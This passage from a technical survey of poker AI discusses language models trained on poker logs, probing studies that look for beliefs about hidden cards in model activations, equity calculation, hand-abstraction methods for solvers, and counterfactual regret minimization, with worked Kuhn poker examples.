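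The selection of players has problems too. Maugin counts a win rate of 60 mbb/hand as a clear advantage over an opponent, so many players in the top group were probably lucky over a small number of hands. These logs also contain few good folds where the model can see the folded cards, because a player who reaches a showdown has not folded.

SpinGPT avoids this problem because it learned from Maugin's own log. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on those 320,000 decisions took ten hours on one processor. The model chose the professional's exact action and amount 80% of the time. A perfect score is impossible, because a player who raises 70% of the time and calls 30% in the same spot can be predicted correctly at most 70% of the time. The model did worst when the professional bet, checking instead in about a quarter of those cases.

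The copy at first lost heavily to Slumbot because it kept moving all in. That is often right with 25 big blinds, the starting stack in the professional's tournaments, but Slumbot plays with 200, and the training data had no examples at that depth. Maugin replaced each all-in with a smaller bet or raise, and the patched copy won by 13.4 ± 12.9 bb/100 over 30,000 hands, an interval that runs from almost no advantage to a huge one. This suggests that the ± 49 mbb/hand (4.9 bb/100) reported for PokerGPT may be too narrow. With swings as large as SpinGPT's, 10,000 hands would give an interval of about ± 22 bb/100, wide enough to include a loss.

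To get beyond the professional's habits, Maugin then trained the copy on 270,000 hands from a solver, mixed with 50,000 of the original ones. (*PokerBench* also fine-tuned small models on solver decisions.) The new version beat the old one by 13.2 ± 7.24 bb/100 over 10,000 hands at 25 big blinds, so it learned something from the solver hands that it hadn't learned from copying. It has never played Slumbot, and beating its predecessor doesn't show that it is near equilibrium. Its training also rewarded only the solver's highest-value action. When correct play mixes several actions, they are worth the same, so tiny differences decide which one is rewarded, and the model doesn't learn how often to choose each.

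### A search for beliefs inside a model

A model might predict actions well by inferring which cards the players hold. Kamel and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside a model. Earlier researchers had trained a model on lists of Othello moves and reconstructed the board from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. In poker, the counterpart of the board would be a belief about the hidden cards, much like a range.

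Their argument starts from a standard identity. If $z$ stands for the hidden cards, then

$$P(\text{next item}\mid\text{history})=\sum_z P(\text{next item}\mid z,\text{history})\,P(z\mid\text{history}).$$

The last factor is the belief. Kamel and colleagues conclude that a good predictor must contain at least as much information as the belief does. This conclusion is too strong, because the model needs only the total on the left, and many different beliefs can produce the same total.

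The researchers trained the model on two million hands of six-player no-limit hold'em that they had simulated. Each simulated player estimated its equity, which is the share of the pot it would win on average if betting stopped and the remaining cards were dealt. It then acted on a combination of that estimate and its playing style. Seven randomly chosen settings determined the style, including how often the player bluffed and how much it bet. The players never adapted to one another.

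The model had 87 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In each hand, the researchers replaced some items with a gap marker and moved those items later in the text, after an answer marker. During training, they scored the model only on these answers. Training made 13 passes through the data and took about seven hours on one processor.

The researchers then froze the model and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict particular quantities from its activations. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations. The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer.

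| What the probe had to recover | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the player's hand, such as a pair or two pair | about 80% correct | about 98% correct |
| An action hidden from the model | about 80% correct | about 80% correct |
| Player one's equity, with all other private cards hidden | not reported | correlation of 0.59 |

The researchers left straights and flushes out of the hand-rank test because these hands were too rare in the data. They also limited the number of examples of common ranks so that a probe couldn't score well by always answering "high card". When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, hands of the same rank formed clusters, and some of the plots were triangular. The researchers suggest that the corners might be confident beliefs about hand rank and the interior might be mixtures, but a player who can see its own cards and the board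 knows its current hand rank.

### What the probes show

The hand-rank result is good evidence that the activations encode the visible cards, but weaker evidence that the model computes the hand they make. A small neural network given the cards can learn to recognise a pair by checking whether two of them match, so the nonlinear probe may have computed part of the hand rank itself. The drop from 98% with the nonlinear probe to 80% with the linear probe fits that explanation.

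A standard check is to run the same probes on an untrained network of the same design. Random weights still pass on information about the input, so a probe may do well on a network that has learned nothing. The paper reports no such control in its main text or appendix, so readers can't tell how much of the 98% comes from training.

The paper offers the equity result as its evidence of a belief. A correlation of 0.59 means that the probe accounts for about 35% of the variance in equity ($0.59^2\approx0.35$). The paper describes no step that adjusts the opponents' possible hands for their betting. Equity against random hands depends only on the player's own cards, the shared cards and the number of opponents left, so someone who ignored every bet could calculate it. The probe could therefore reach 0.59, or much higher, on a model that represents nothing about its opponents' hands.

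Player one's betting is another source of information. The simulated players chose their actions partly by equity, so a raise from player one suggests that its equity is high. A probe could learn this pattern and get a moderate correlation without using the cards.

The signal is also strongest in the first few of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, and fades after that. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information that isn't needed for prediction. That may be right, but it would mean that the model makes little use of equity when it predicts. An inference about an opponent has to combine several bets with the cards, so it would probably appear only after some processing. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found this pattern in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, where they probed three larger language models for an opponent's type in simple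 matrix games. The early layers contained almost no usable information about the opponent's type, and the signal peaked much later.

The appendix by Kamel and colleagues describes better tests, including linear probes for opponents' ranges and edits to the activations that should change the predicted action, but gives no results for either. Its theory also implies that a linear probe should be able to read a belief, yet the equity result comes from a nonlinear probe. The study shows that a model trained on poker text keeps track of visible cards and of something related to hand strength, but not that it holds beliefs about hidden cards.

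Kamel and colleagues say they used synthetic hands because complete records are lacking, which is a fair reason for six-player no-limit hold'em. The human hands already public in the October 2024 version of *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* lack most folded cards, and the Pluribus hands are too few to train on. But the computer competition's heads-up logs are large and complete, and a two-player game would have been a simpler setting in which to look for beliefs. The Pluribus hands would also have been enough for a test on real play, which Kamel and colleagues say was impossible for lack of data.

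### Testing for beliefs about opponents' cards

Because the researchers wrote the rules for the players in the synthetic hands, they could have calculated what a perfect observer would believe about an opponent's cards after each bet, but the study didn't use this advantage. A convincing experiment would compare hands in which player one has the same cards, sees the same board and takes the same actions, but an opponent bets differently. Player one's equity against random hands would be the same, while the correct beliefs about the opponent's cards would differ. The predictions of a probe for those cards should follow the correct beliefs, and should be more accurate than those of the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw list of cards and bets.

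Sobotka and colleagues came close to this with an enlarged Kuhn poker, which has three players, twenty cards and up to three betting rounds. Copies of the same language model played all three seats. Linear probes identified an opponent's card significantly more often than random guessing or always naming the most common card. The probes were also more accurate than the model's own answers when it was asked for the card, although they had been trained on about 1,300 hands and the model had received no such training.

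The researchers also tested whether the beliefs changed correctly after each action. For two possible cards $z$ and $z'$, Bayes' rule requires

$$\log\frac{b_{\text{after}}(z)}{b_{\text{after}}(z')}-\log\frac{b_{\text{before}}(z)}{b_{\text{before}}(z')}=\log\frac{P(\text{action}\mid z)}{P(\text{action}\mid z')},$$

where $b$ is the belief. In the earlier river example, where the opponent bet every strong hand and a quarter of its weak ones, a bet should multiply the odds of a strong hand by four. Sobotka and colleagues obtained the probabilities on the right by asking the opposing model how it would act with each card. The changes in the probes' beliefs correlated with the correct ones at first, but by the third turn the correlation had fallen below half its initial value.

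This is better evidence of beliefs than an equity probe can give, but the researchers ran one control in the matrix games and not in poker. They trained a linear predictor directly on the visible information, and it did about as well as chance at predicting the opponent's type, while the probe did much better. In poker, a large bet tends to mean a high card, and a linear probe could learn that from the betting record even if the model had inferred nothing.

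Probes that recover visible information well may still recover hidden information poorly. *SkyNet* (2026) applied linear probes to a program that plays a card game with face-down cards. The probes explained 75% to 85% of the variance in the number of face-down cards, which players can see. For the total value of the opponent's hidden cards, probes on the standard program did no better than guessing the average, and probes on a version with extra training outputs explained only 17% of the variance.

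A model can also represent a belief without using it. Sobotka and colleagues altered models' activations to indicate that an opponent held a higher card, then checked whether each model's play shifted toward its usual play against a higher card. For gpt-oss-20B, the smallest of the three models, the play shifted that way about half the time, which is no better than chance. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer case outside poker, in a task where a model predicts a sequence generated by hidden states. A probe could read the correct belief from OLMo-2-1B's activations, but replacing those activations did not change the model's predictions as expected.

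Programmers can train a model directly to predict hidden cards. For the three-player card game dou dizhu, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a separate model that predicts which opponent holds each unseen card. The program uses those predictions when it searches for a move, and the researchers can score them against the actual deal.

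## How equity is calculated and what it omits

Kamel and colleagues had their simulated players bet according to equity, the average share of the pot a hand would win if there were no further betting. Many poker programs use equity because they can calculate it from the cards alone. But a hand's value also depends on the betting still to come, which equity leaves out.

### Counting the cards to come

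Suppose one player holds 7♥6♥, another holds K♠Q♦, and the board after the turn is K♥9♥2♣J♠. The pair of kings is ahead. The first player needs one more heart to make a flush, and nine of the thirteen hearts are still in the deck. With both hands and the board known, 44 cards could come on the river. The first player wins with any of the nine hearts and loses with the other 35 cards, so the flush draw has an equity of 9/44, or 20.5%, and the kings have the other 79.5%.

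In general, if $W$ of the $N$ ways to complete the board win and $T$ of them tie, equity against one known hand is

$$E=\frac{W+\tfrac12 T}{N}.$$

A player rarely knows the opponent's hand, so the useful figure is equity against a range. This is the average of the equities against each hand $o$ in the range, weighted by the probability $r(o)$ that the opponent holds it:

$$E(\text{range})=\frac{\sum_o r(o)\,E(o)}{\sum_o r(o)}.$$

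The sums leave out any opposing hand that contains a card the player can see, which changes the odds. For example, if the player holds one ace, the opponent can have a pair of aces in three ways instead of six.

With several opponents, a player who ties with $k-1$ others gets $1/k$ of the pot. Multiplying the equities against each opponent can give a very wrong answer, because the same card can beat several opponents at once. Suppose a third player holds A♣J♦ in the example. The flush draw has 20.5% equity against either opponent alone, and multiplying gives 4%. But a heart beats both opponents, and nine of the 42 unseen cards are hearts, so the true equity is 9/42, or 21.4%.

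Exact enumeration, which means going through every possible case, is cheap late in a hand and expensive early on:

| Stage | Cases with both hands known | Cases with one opponent's hand unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,712,304 | 2,097,572,400 |
| After the flop | 990 | 1,070,190 |
| After the turn | 44 | 45,540 |
| After the river | 1 | 990 |

The first column counts the ways to choose the missing shared cards from the unseen ones. The second column multiplies that count by the number of hands the opponent could hold. Adding a second unknown opponent raises the second column's figure after the turn from 45,540 to about 41 million.

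### Ranking hands quickly

Each case ends with a showdown, so a program needs a fast way to decide which hand wins. There are 2,598,960 five-card hands but only 7,462 different strengths, because suits matter only for flushes.

| Type of hand | Different strengths |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 10 |
| Four of a kind | 156 |
| Full house | 156 |
| Flush | 1,277 |
| Straight | 10 |
| Three of a kind | 858 |
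| Two pair | 858 |
| One pair | 2,860 |
| High card | 1,277 |

Four of a kind, for instance, has 13 possible ranks for the four cards and 12 for the fifth, which makes 156 combinations of ranks. There are 1,287 ways to choose five different ranks. Ten of those are straights, which leaves 1,277 for flushes and the same number for high-card hands.

A hand evaluator is a program that turns cards into one of these strengths, usually with lookup tables. One common design gives each rank a prime number, from 2 for a deuce to 41 for an ace, and multiplies the five numbers together. The hand K-K-Q-J-9 becomes 37 × 37 × 31 × 29 × 19 = 23,383,889. No other set of ranks has that product, and the order of the cards doesn't change it, so the program can use the product to look up the hand's strength. Flushes have a separate table.

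A hold'em player makes the best five-card hand from seven cards, which can be chosen in 21 ways. A program can check all 21 or store the rank of every seven-card hand in advance. There are 133,784,560 such hands, so at two bytes per rank the table takes up about 268 megabytes, which fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory. Researchers seldom write their own hand evaluators. *Poker Arena* (2026), a test of language models, uses an existing one to avoid mistakes in splitting pots.

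Suit symmetry reduces the work further. Before the flop no suit is better than another, so A♠K♠ and A♥K♥ have the same equity against a random hand. The 1,326 starting hands therefore reduce to 169, of which 13 are pairs, 78 have two cards of the same suit and 78 have two different suits. Symmetry also helps on later rounds, but never by more than a factor of 24, the number of ways to rename four suits. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists 169 different combinations of private and shared cards before the flop, 1,286,792 on the flop, 55,190,538 on the turn and 2,428,287,420 on the river.

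Solvers have a harder job than calculators because they need the equity of every hand one player could hold against the other player's whole range, and they need it at every showdown in the game. On a complete board each player has 1,081 possible hands, so comparing them pair by pair takes about a million steps. Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, use a shortcut that other researchers published in 2011. The program sorts the hands by strength and goes through them from weakest to strongest, keeping a running total $S$ of the probability of the opponent's hands it has passed. When it reaches a hand with cards $a$ and $b$, that total covers everything weaker. Some of those weaker hands contain $a$ or $b$, however, and the opponent cannot hold them. The program therefore keeps a running total for each card too, and the probability of beating the opponent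 is proportional to

$$S-S_a-S_b.$$

Nothing is subtracted twice, because only the player's own hand contains both $a$ and $b$. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of hands instead of its square. The shortcut gives exactly the same answer as the slow method, but it works only in games where showdown hands can be ranked in a single order from worst to best.

Li and Huang also split the solver's work across several processors. On a desktop machine, this made the solver 3.3 to 3.4 times as fast after the flop. One pass through a game tree with more than a billion histories then took about 50 milliseconds.

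### Sampling instead of counting

When there are too many cases to count, a program can deal the missing cards at random many times and record how often the hand wins. If the true equity is $p$ and there are no ties, the standard error after $n$ deals is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the flush draw, 10,000 deals give a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so an estimate will usually fall between 19.6% and 21.3%. Halving the error takes four times as many deals. *Poker Arena* uses 1,000 deals per decision, which gives an error of about 1.3 points on a similar hand. *CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on programs that adapt to their opponents, uses 3,000, which gives an error of about 0.7 points.

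Sampling is unnecessary in the example, where counting 44 cards gives the exact answer. It is most useful before the flop and against several opponents with wide ranges.

### What a call is worth

Now suppose there are 100 chips in the pot after the turn, and the player with the kings bets 50. Calling costs 50 chips and creates a pot of 200, so with no further betting the flush draw needs an equity of 50/200, or 25%. It has only 20.5%. If both players simply turned over their cards after the call, the caller would win 150 chips with nine cards and lose 50 with the other 35, for an average of

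$$\frac{9}{44}\times 150-\frac{35}{44}\times 50\approx -9.1 \text{ chips}.$$

But there is another round of betting. Suppose the caller wins an average of $X$ further chips whenever a heart comes, and gives up without losing any more when it doesn't. The call then makes money if

$$\frac{9}{44}(150+X)>\frac{35}{44}\times 50,$$

which means that $X$ must be greater than about 44 chips. If the caller bets 100 after making the flush, for example, the opponent has to call more than 44% of the time. Whether that is likely depends on the opponent, who will also notice the third heart on the board.

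The player can also make money with the draw by bluffing when no heart comes. A bet of 100 into the pot of 200 wins 200 chips if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds more than about 37% of the time, the call on the turn is profitable even if the flush never wins an extra chip.

The same hand with the same equity can be a good call or a bad one, because its expected value includes all later betting and so depends on what both players do on the river. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) therefore distinguishes three numbers: a hand's equity against the opponent's current range, the equity it needs to call, and its expected value.

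Later betting can also make a hand worth less than its equity share of the pot. The player with K♠Q♦ has 79.5% equity but may call a bet and lose to a flush, or fold to a bluff.

Equity can be a poor guide to betting even against an opponent who never folds. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested a program against an opponent who called every bet, with stacks of 200 big blinds. The program moved all in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, and it won about 34 big blinds per hand. When they made it wait until the turn, it won 49. The best possible result is about 50, which a player gets by waiting until all the cards are out and then moving all in with every hand that is more likely to win than lose. Moving all in early with 55% equity is profitable, but it gives up the chance to see more cards before deciding whether to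 risk the chips.

Sampling errors matter much less than this. With an equity of 26%, calling 50 chips for a final pot of 200 earns 2 chips on average if there is no more betting. An estimate from 1,000 deals would fall below the required 25% a little under a quarter of the time, and the player would wrongly fold, giving up only those 2 chips on average. Large errors in the estimate could lead to more costly mistakes, but they are very rare.

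### A precise answer for the wrong range

The figure of 20.5% is exact, but only if the opponent really has a hand like K♠Q♦. Here is the equity of 7♥6♥ on the same board against other holdings:

| Opponent's cards | Equity of 7♥6♥ |
|---|---|
| Q♠T♠ (a straight) | 20.5% |
| 9♠9♦ (three nines) | 15.9% |
| A♥Q♥ (a better flush draw) | 13.6% |
| 5♠4♠ (nothing) | 88.6% |
| Any two cards, all equally likely | 32.4% |

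Against three nines, two of the nine hearts that complete the player's flush also pair the board and give the opponent a full house. Against the better flush draw, a heart gives the opponent the higher flush, so the player can win only by pairing the seven or the six.

The last row can mislead because a calculator normally gives equity against a random hand when the opponent's hand is left blank. Here that equity is 32.4%, well above the 25% needed, so calling appears to earn about 15 chips. If the opponent would bet only with a pair of kings or better, the same call loses at least 9 chips before any river betting. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. To tell which one applies, the player has to know how often the opponent bets with each hand, which more samples would not reveal.

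Small changes in the range can reverse the decision. If the opponent usually has K♠Q♦ but sometimes bluffs with 5♠4♠, the flush draw reaches 25% equity once bluffs make up one in fifteen bets.

Even then, the equity against the bluff is hard to realize. With seven-high the player is ahead of 5♠4♠, but if the opponent bluffs again on the river, the player will probably fold the better hand. The calculation still counts that hand as a win because it assumes that every hand reaches a showdown.

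Li's thesis includes two programs that play by this kind of equity, which ignores the opponent's bets. One program compares its equity with fixed cutoffs, and the other also weighs it against the price of a call. Over 1,000 hands against Slumbot, they lost 100,950 and 111,050 chips. A program that checked when it could and otherwise folded lost 80,450. A thousand hands are too few to prove that the equity rules are worse than folding, but they clearly didn't produce a competent player. (The same calculator did help the language models in the thesis, mostly against very simple opponents.)

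### Hand strength and hand potential

The first serious poker programs used more than a single equity figure. *PokerSkill* (2026) describes Loki, an early program from the University of Alberta, as combining hand-strength estimates, a model of the opponent and betting rules written by hand. In *The Challenge of Poker*, Billings and colleagues explain how the estimates worked.

Hand strength is the share of the opponent's possible hands that a player beats right now, with ties counting as half. On the board K♥9♥2♣J♠, an opponent of the player with K♠Q♦ could hold 1,035 different hands. Of these, 948 are worse, 6 are equal and 81 are better, so the hand strength is

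$$\frac{948+3}{1035}\approx 91.9\%.$$

The same count for 7♥6♥ gives only 12.0%, because it beats 120 hands and ties with 9.

Hand potential covers the cards to come. Positive potential is the chance that a hand which is currently behind will end up ahead, and negative potential is the chance that a hand which is ahead will be overtaken. Leaving ties aside, the probability of winning a showdown is

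$$P(\text{win})=HS\times(1-N)+(1-HS)\times P,$$

where $HS$ is hand strength, $P$ is positive potential and $N$ is negative potential. For 7♥6♥, potential raises the chance of winning against a random hand from 12.0% to 32.4%.

The program could calculate equity directly, but keeping the parts separate is useful because they justify different bets. Billings and colleagues sometimes set negative potential to zero so that the program would bet a strong hand aggressively even when the opponent might be drawing to a better one. Betting such a hand right away makes sense because the opponent must either pay to see the next card or fold.

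The Alberta programs also dealt with the problem of the range by updating the opponent's range after every action, so a raise from a cautious opponent lowered the estimated strength of the program's own hand. The quality of this estimate depended on the opponent model. The betting rules also limited the programs, and *PokerSkill* attributes their lack of strategic depth to these rules.

### Grouping hands for a solver

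Later programs replaced the betting rules with strategies computed by solvers and used equity for a new purpose. Even after accounting for suit symmetry, there are 55 million combinations of private and shared cards on the turn, and each can occur after many different betting sequences. Researchers made the game smaller through card abstraction, which groups similar hands into "buckets" and makes the program play every hand in a bucket the same way. A solver finds a strategy for the smaller game, and the program then uses it in the real one. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports that most of the top programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition worked this way by 2012.

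The simplest automatic method groups hands by their average equity against a random opponent. Researchers call this average "expected hand strength" (EHS). Billings and colleagues, however, use EHS for "effective hand strength", which combines a hand's strength and potential.

Equity is an average, so two hands can have the same equity but differ in how much the player will learn from the river card. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot on the turn, and the opponent will bet another 100 on the river whatever happens. Two players each have a hand with 50% equity. The first player's hand will win half the time, but the player won't be able to tell from the river card whether it has won. The second player has a draw, which the river will turn into a certain winner half the time and a certain loser otherwise.

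The first player can do no better than call the river bet every time, which wins 200 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half, for an average of 50. The player with the draw calls only after hitting it, and averages 100. The two hands should also be played differently on the turn, where moving all in for 100 and getting called earns either hand 50 on average. The first player loses nothing by doing this, but the player with the draw gives up half the hand's value. A program that put both hands in one group would have to play at least one of them badly.

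A better method uses the whole distribution of future equity. The program calculates the hand's equity for each possible river card, then groups hands with similar distributions. Programs often measure the difference between two distributions with the earth mover's distance. This treats each distribution as a heap of earth and finds the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. In the example, the first hand's equity is always 50%, while the draw's is 0% half the time and 100% the other half. Turning one distribution into the other means moving everything by 50 points, so the distance is 0.5, although the averages are identical. Fu and colleagues report that DeepStack, Pluribus and Libratus, a program that beat heads-up professionals in 2017, all used groupings of this kind.

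Even a rough description of the distribution helps. *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) compared methods on two turn positions from the published Libratus material, with 50 groups of hands in each. It measured exploitability, the amount a perfect counter-strategy would gain relative to equilibrium play. Grouping hands by average equity gave strategies exploitable for 1.9% and 5.9% of the pot. Also including the spread of each hand's results across river cards reduced these figures to 0.5% and 2.5%.

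### What equity leaves out of a grouping

No more cards are dealt after the river, so the distribution shrinks to three numbers: how many of the opponent's 990 possible hands win, lose and tie. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports only 20,687 different sets of these numbers among the 2.4 billion combinations of cards. A hand that was strong from the flop onwards can therefore end up in the same group as a draw that was completed on the last card. A sensible player would have bet the two hands differently on earlier rounds, and the opponent will have drawn conclusions from those bets, so the hands may need different play on the river.

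In *KrwEmd*, Fu and colleagues keep some of that history by recording each hand's chances of winning, losing and tying on the current and earlier rounds. They then take a weighted sum of the earth mover's distances for each round. Their test game has a 40-card deck, two private cards and two shared ones. With 396 groups in the last round, their strategies were less exploitable than those from average equity or the older distance method. The best weights were 16 for the latest round, 4 for the one before and 1 for the first, so earlier rounds helped but counted for less.

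The improved method took 341 seconds to group hands, compared with 11 for average equity. In real hold'em, it would have to sort 577 million kinds of hand on the river. Fu and colleagues have tested its play only in the small game.

Equity also omits how a player's cards limit what the opponent can hold. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, give the example of A♥2♠ on a board of 7♥9♥Q♥3♦K♣. The hand is only ace-high, so its equity is low. But because the player holds the ace of hearts, the opponent cannot have the best flush, which makes the hand a better bluff than equally weak hands without that card.

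Their method groups hands by expected value instead. It first runs a solver briefly on the ungrouped game. After ten passes the strategy is still poor, but the hands are already in nearly the right order of value. The program records what each hand is worth at every later decision and groups the hands with similar records. On river positions in hold'em, with 50 groups and a longer first run of 500 passes, the method had an exploitability of 0.24% of the pot, compared with 0.33% for grouping by equity. With 200 groups, ten passes were too few, and the method did slightly worse than grouping by equity.

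The gains were much larger in a variant with two boards and a split pot, where a hand can be strong on one board and weak on the other. With 200 groups and the longer first run, exploitability fell by 86%. The method requires running the game at least briefly without grouping, which is feasible for a single river position but not for the whole of no-limit hold'em.

*Abstraction Agent* aims to form the groups without equity calculators or solver runs. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the rules and proposes features such as the chance of improving or the risk of being overtaken. It then scores every hand on each feature, and an ordinary clustering program forms the groups. With 100 groups, exploitability was 62% lower than with average equity, but with 20 groups it was 28% higher. With 50, it was lower than with average equity but higher than with the method that adds the spread of results.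 Two smaller language models did worse than average equity with both 50 and 100 groups.

GPT-5.5 may have remembered advice from poker books. To check, Li and Huang invented a betting game about rovers racing over unknown terrain. The model's features beat grouping by average distance at every size, which suggests that the model can work out useful features from rules alone.

Methods that don't use knowledge of poker can perform much worse than those that do. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) groups situations with tools made for comparing the meanings of words. In thirteen-card Kuhn poker, this method did better than random grouping but worse than a method designed for poker hands.

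Researchers cannot judge a grouping just by how finely it separates hands. Johanson and colleagues cite experiments with toy poker games in which splitting groups further made the resulting strategy much easier to beat. Lisý and Bowling blame card grouping for most of the weaknesses they found in no-limit programs. More computing time does not solve the problem either. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that a strategy became more exploitable in the real game while it got steadily closer to equilibrium in the simplified one.

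## How agents are trained toward equilibrium play

Most solvers find near-equilibrium strategies by playing against themselves and adjusting their decisions after every pass through the game. The adjustments depend on regret, which measures how much more the solver would have won by acting differently.

### Regret and regret matching

A player's regret for an action is the total it would have won by always taking that action, minus the total it did win, with the opponent's play unchanged. If $\sigma^t$ stands for both players' strategies in round $t$ and $\sigma^t_{\text{opp}}$ for the opponent's, then after $T$ rounds

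$$R^T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(a,\sigma^t_{\text{opp}})-u(\sigma^t)\right],$$

where $u$ is the player's average winnings. Positive regret means that the player should have taken the action more often.

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, uses the total regret for each action to set the player's next strategy. The player ignores actions with negative regret and chooses among the others in proportion to their regret. If the regrets are 30 for calling, 10 for folding and −20 for raising, the player calls 75% of the time, folds 25% of the time and never raises. If no action has positive regret, the player picks one at random.

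Applying regret matching directly to a whole game would mean keeping a regret total for every complete plan of play. In Kuhn poker, each player chooses between two actions at each of six information sets, which makes 64 plans. In Leduc hold'em, each player has 144 information sets and more than $10^{43}$ plans. As *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) explains, the number of plans rules out this approach in all but very small games.

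### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, avoids the problem by running regret matching separately at each information set. The method needs a value for each action $a$ at an information set $I$:

$$v(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{\text{opp}}(h)\,u(h,a).$$

The sum covers every situation $h$ in the information set. The weight $\pi_{\text{opp}}(h)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to $h$, and $u(h,a)$ is the player's average result after taking action $a$ there. The value is called counterfactual because the weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so it measures what the action would be worth if the player were trying to reach this point. If the weight included those choices, a player who currently never checks would learn nothing about what to do after checking.

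On each iteration, CFR goes through the game tree and adds to each action's running total the difference between its value and the value of the current strategy:

$$R^{t}(I,a)=R^{t-1}(I,a)+v^t(I,a)-\sum_{b}\sigma^t(I,b)\,v^t(I,b).$$

Regret matching on the new totals gives the strategy for the next iteration.

Over $T$ iterations, regret matching keeps the total regret at each information set below $\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of possible payoffs and $|A|$ is the number of actions (*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018)). A player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at the separate information sets (*Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025)). The bound on average regret per iteration therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

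CFR converges much faster in practice than its regret bound guarantees. In Kuhn poker, payoffs run from −2 to +2 and each player has six information sets with two actions each, so the bound on average regret is $6\times4\times\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{T}$, or about $34/\sqrt{T}$. This guarantees average regret below a hundredth of a chip only after about 11.5 million iterations.

### The first iterations in Kuhn poker

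CFR starts with both players choosing at random. Suppose player one holds the king. If it bets, player two folds half the time and calls half the time, so player one wins either one chip or two, an average of 1.5. If it checks, player two checks half the time, and player one wins one chip. Otherwise player two bets, and player one either calls and wins two chips or folds and loses one, an average of 0.5. Checking therefore averages 0.75 chips.

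With the king, the random strategy averages 1.125, so betting has a regret of 0.375 and checking −0.375. CFR multiplies both by one third, the chance of being dealt the king, which leaves their ratio unchanged. With the jack, the values are −0.5 for betting and −1.25 for checking, and with the queen they are 0.5 for betting and −0.25 for checking. The regrets are the same for all three cards because a random opponent folds too often whatever player one holds. Only betting has positive regret, so player one bets every hand in the second iteration.

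Player two has been learning from the same random play. It now calls a bet with the king or queen, folds the jack, and bets every hand after a check. Against this strategy, betting the jack loses two chips every time, while checking and then folding loses one. Player one bet every jack in this iteration, so betting adds no regret and checking adds 1. The regret totals before weighting are $0.375$ for betting and $-0.375+1=0.625$ for checking, so in the third iteration player one bets the jack 37.5% of the time.

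| Iteration | Bets with the jack | Bets with the queen | Bets with the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Average of the four | 47% | 65% | 65% |
| At equilibrium | 0% to 33% | 0% | three times the jack's rate |

The queen's betting rate falls more slowly because betting it is a smaller mistake. Against the new player two, betting the queen wins one chip from the jack and loses two to the king, for an average of −0.5, while checking and calling breaks even. The king's betting rate falls too, because player two now bets every hand after a check, so player one wins more by checking the king and calling. This advantage will shrink once player two bluffs less often.

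### Why the average approaches equilibrium

After four iterations, neither the latest strategy nor the average is close to equilibrium. With more iterations, the average is certain to get there. The proof is short. Let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be the players' average strategies, and let $\bar u$ be player one's average winnings over all the iterations. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then

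$$\max_{a}u(a,\bar\sigma_2)-\bar u\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \bar u-\min_{b}u(\bar\sigma_1,b)\le\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality says that no fixed plan would have earned player one much more against everything player two did, which is the same as playing against player two's average strategy. The second says the same for player two, who wins what player one loses. Adding them gives

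$$\max_{a}u(a,\bar\sigma_2)-\min_{b}u(\bar\sigma_1,b)\le2\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses, so neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the average strategies.

This argument does not limit how bad the latest strategy can be. In the earlier river example, the latest strategy can keep swinging between bluffing too much and too little while the average strategy settles at the right rate. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes that in most versions of CFR, the strategies from individual iterations do not converge.

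In a game with several decisions, the average must weight each iteration's strategy at an information set by how often the player's own choices lead there. In the second Kuhn iteration, for example, player one never checks, so that iteration's plan for facing a bet after a check has zero weight in the average.

### Sampling, CFR+ and discounting

A full pass through a large game tree takes too long, so Monte Carlo CFR samples part of the tree on each iteration. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) describes the two usual ways to do this. External sampling tries every action for one player and samples the cards and the opponent's actions. Outcome sampling plays out a single hand. To keep the estimates correct on average, the program divides each sampled result by the probability of sampling it, so the result of a line of play sampled once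 in a thousand hands is multiplied by a thousand. This makes the totals fluctuate, so the method needs more iterations, though each takes far less computation.

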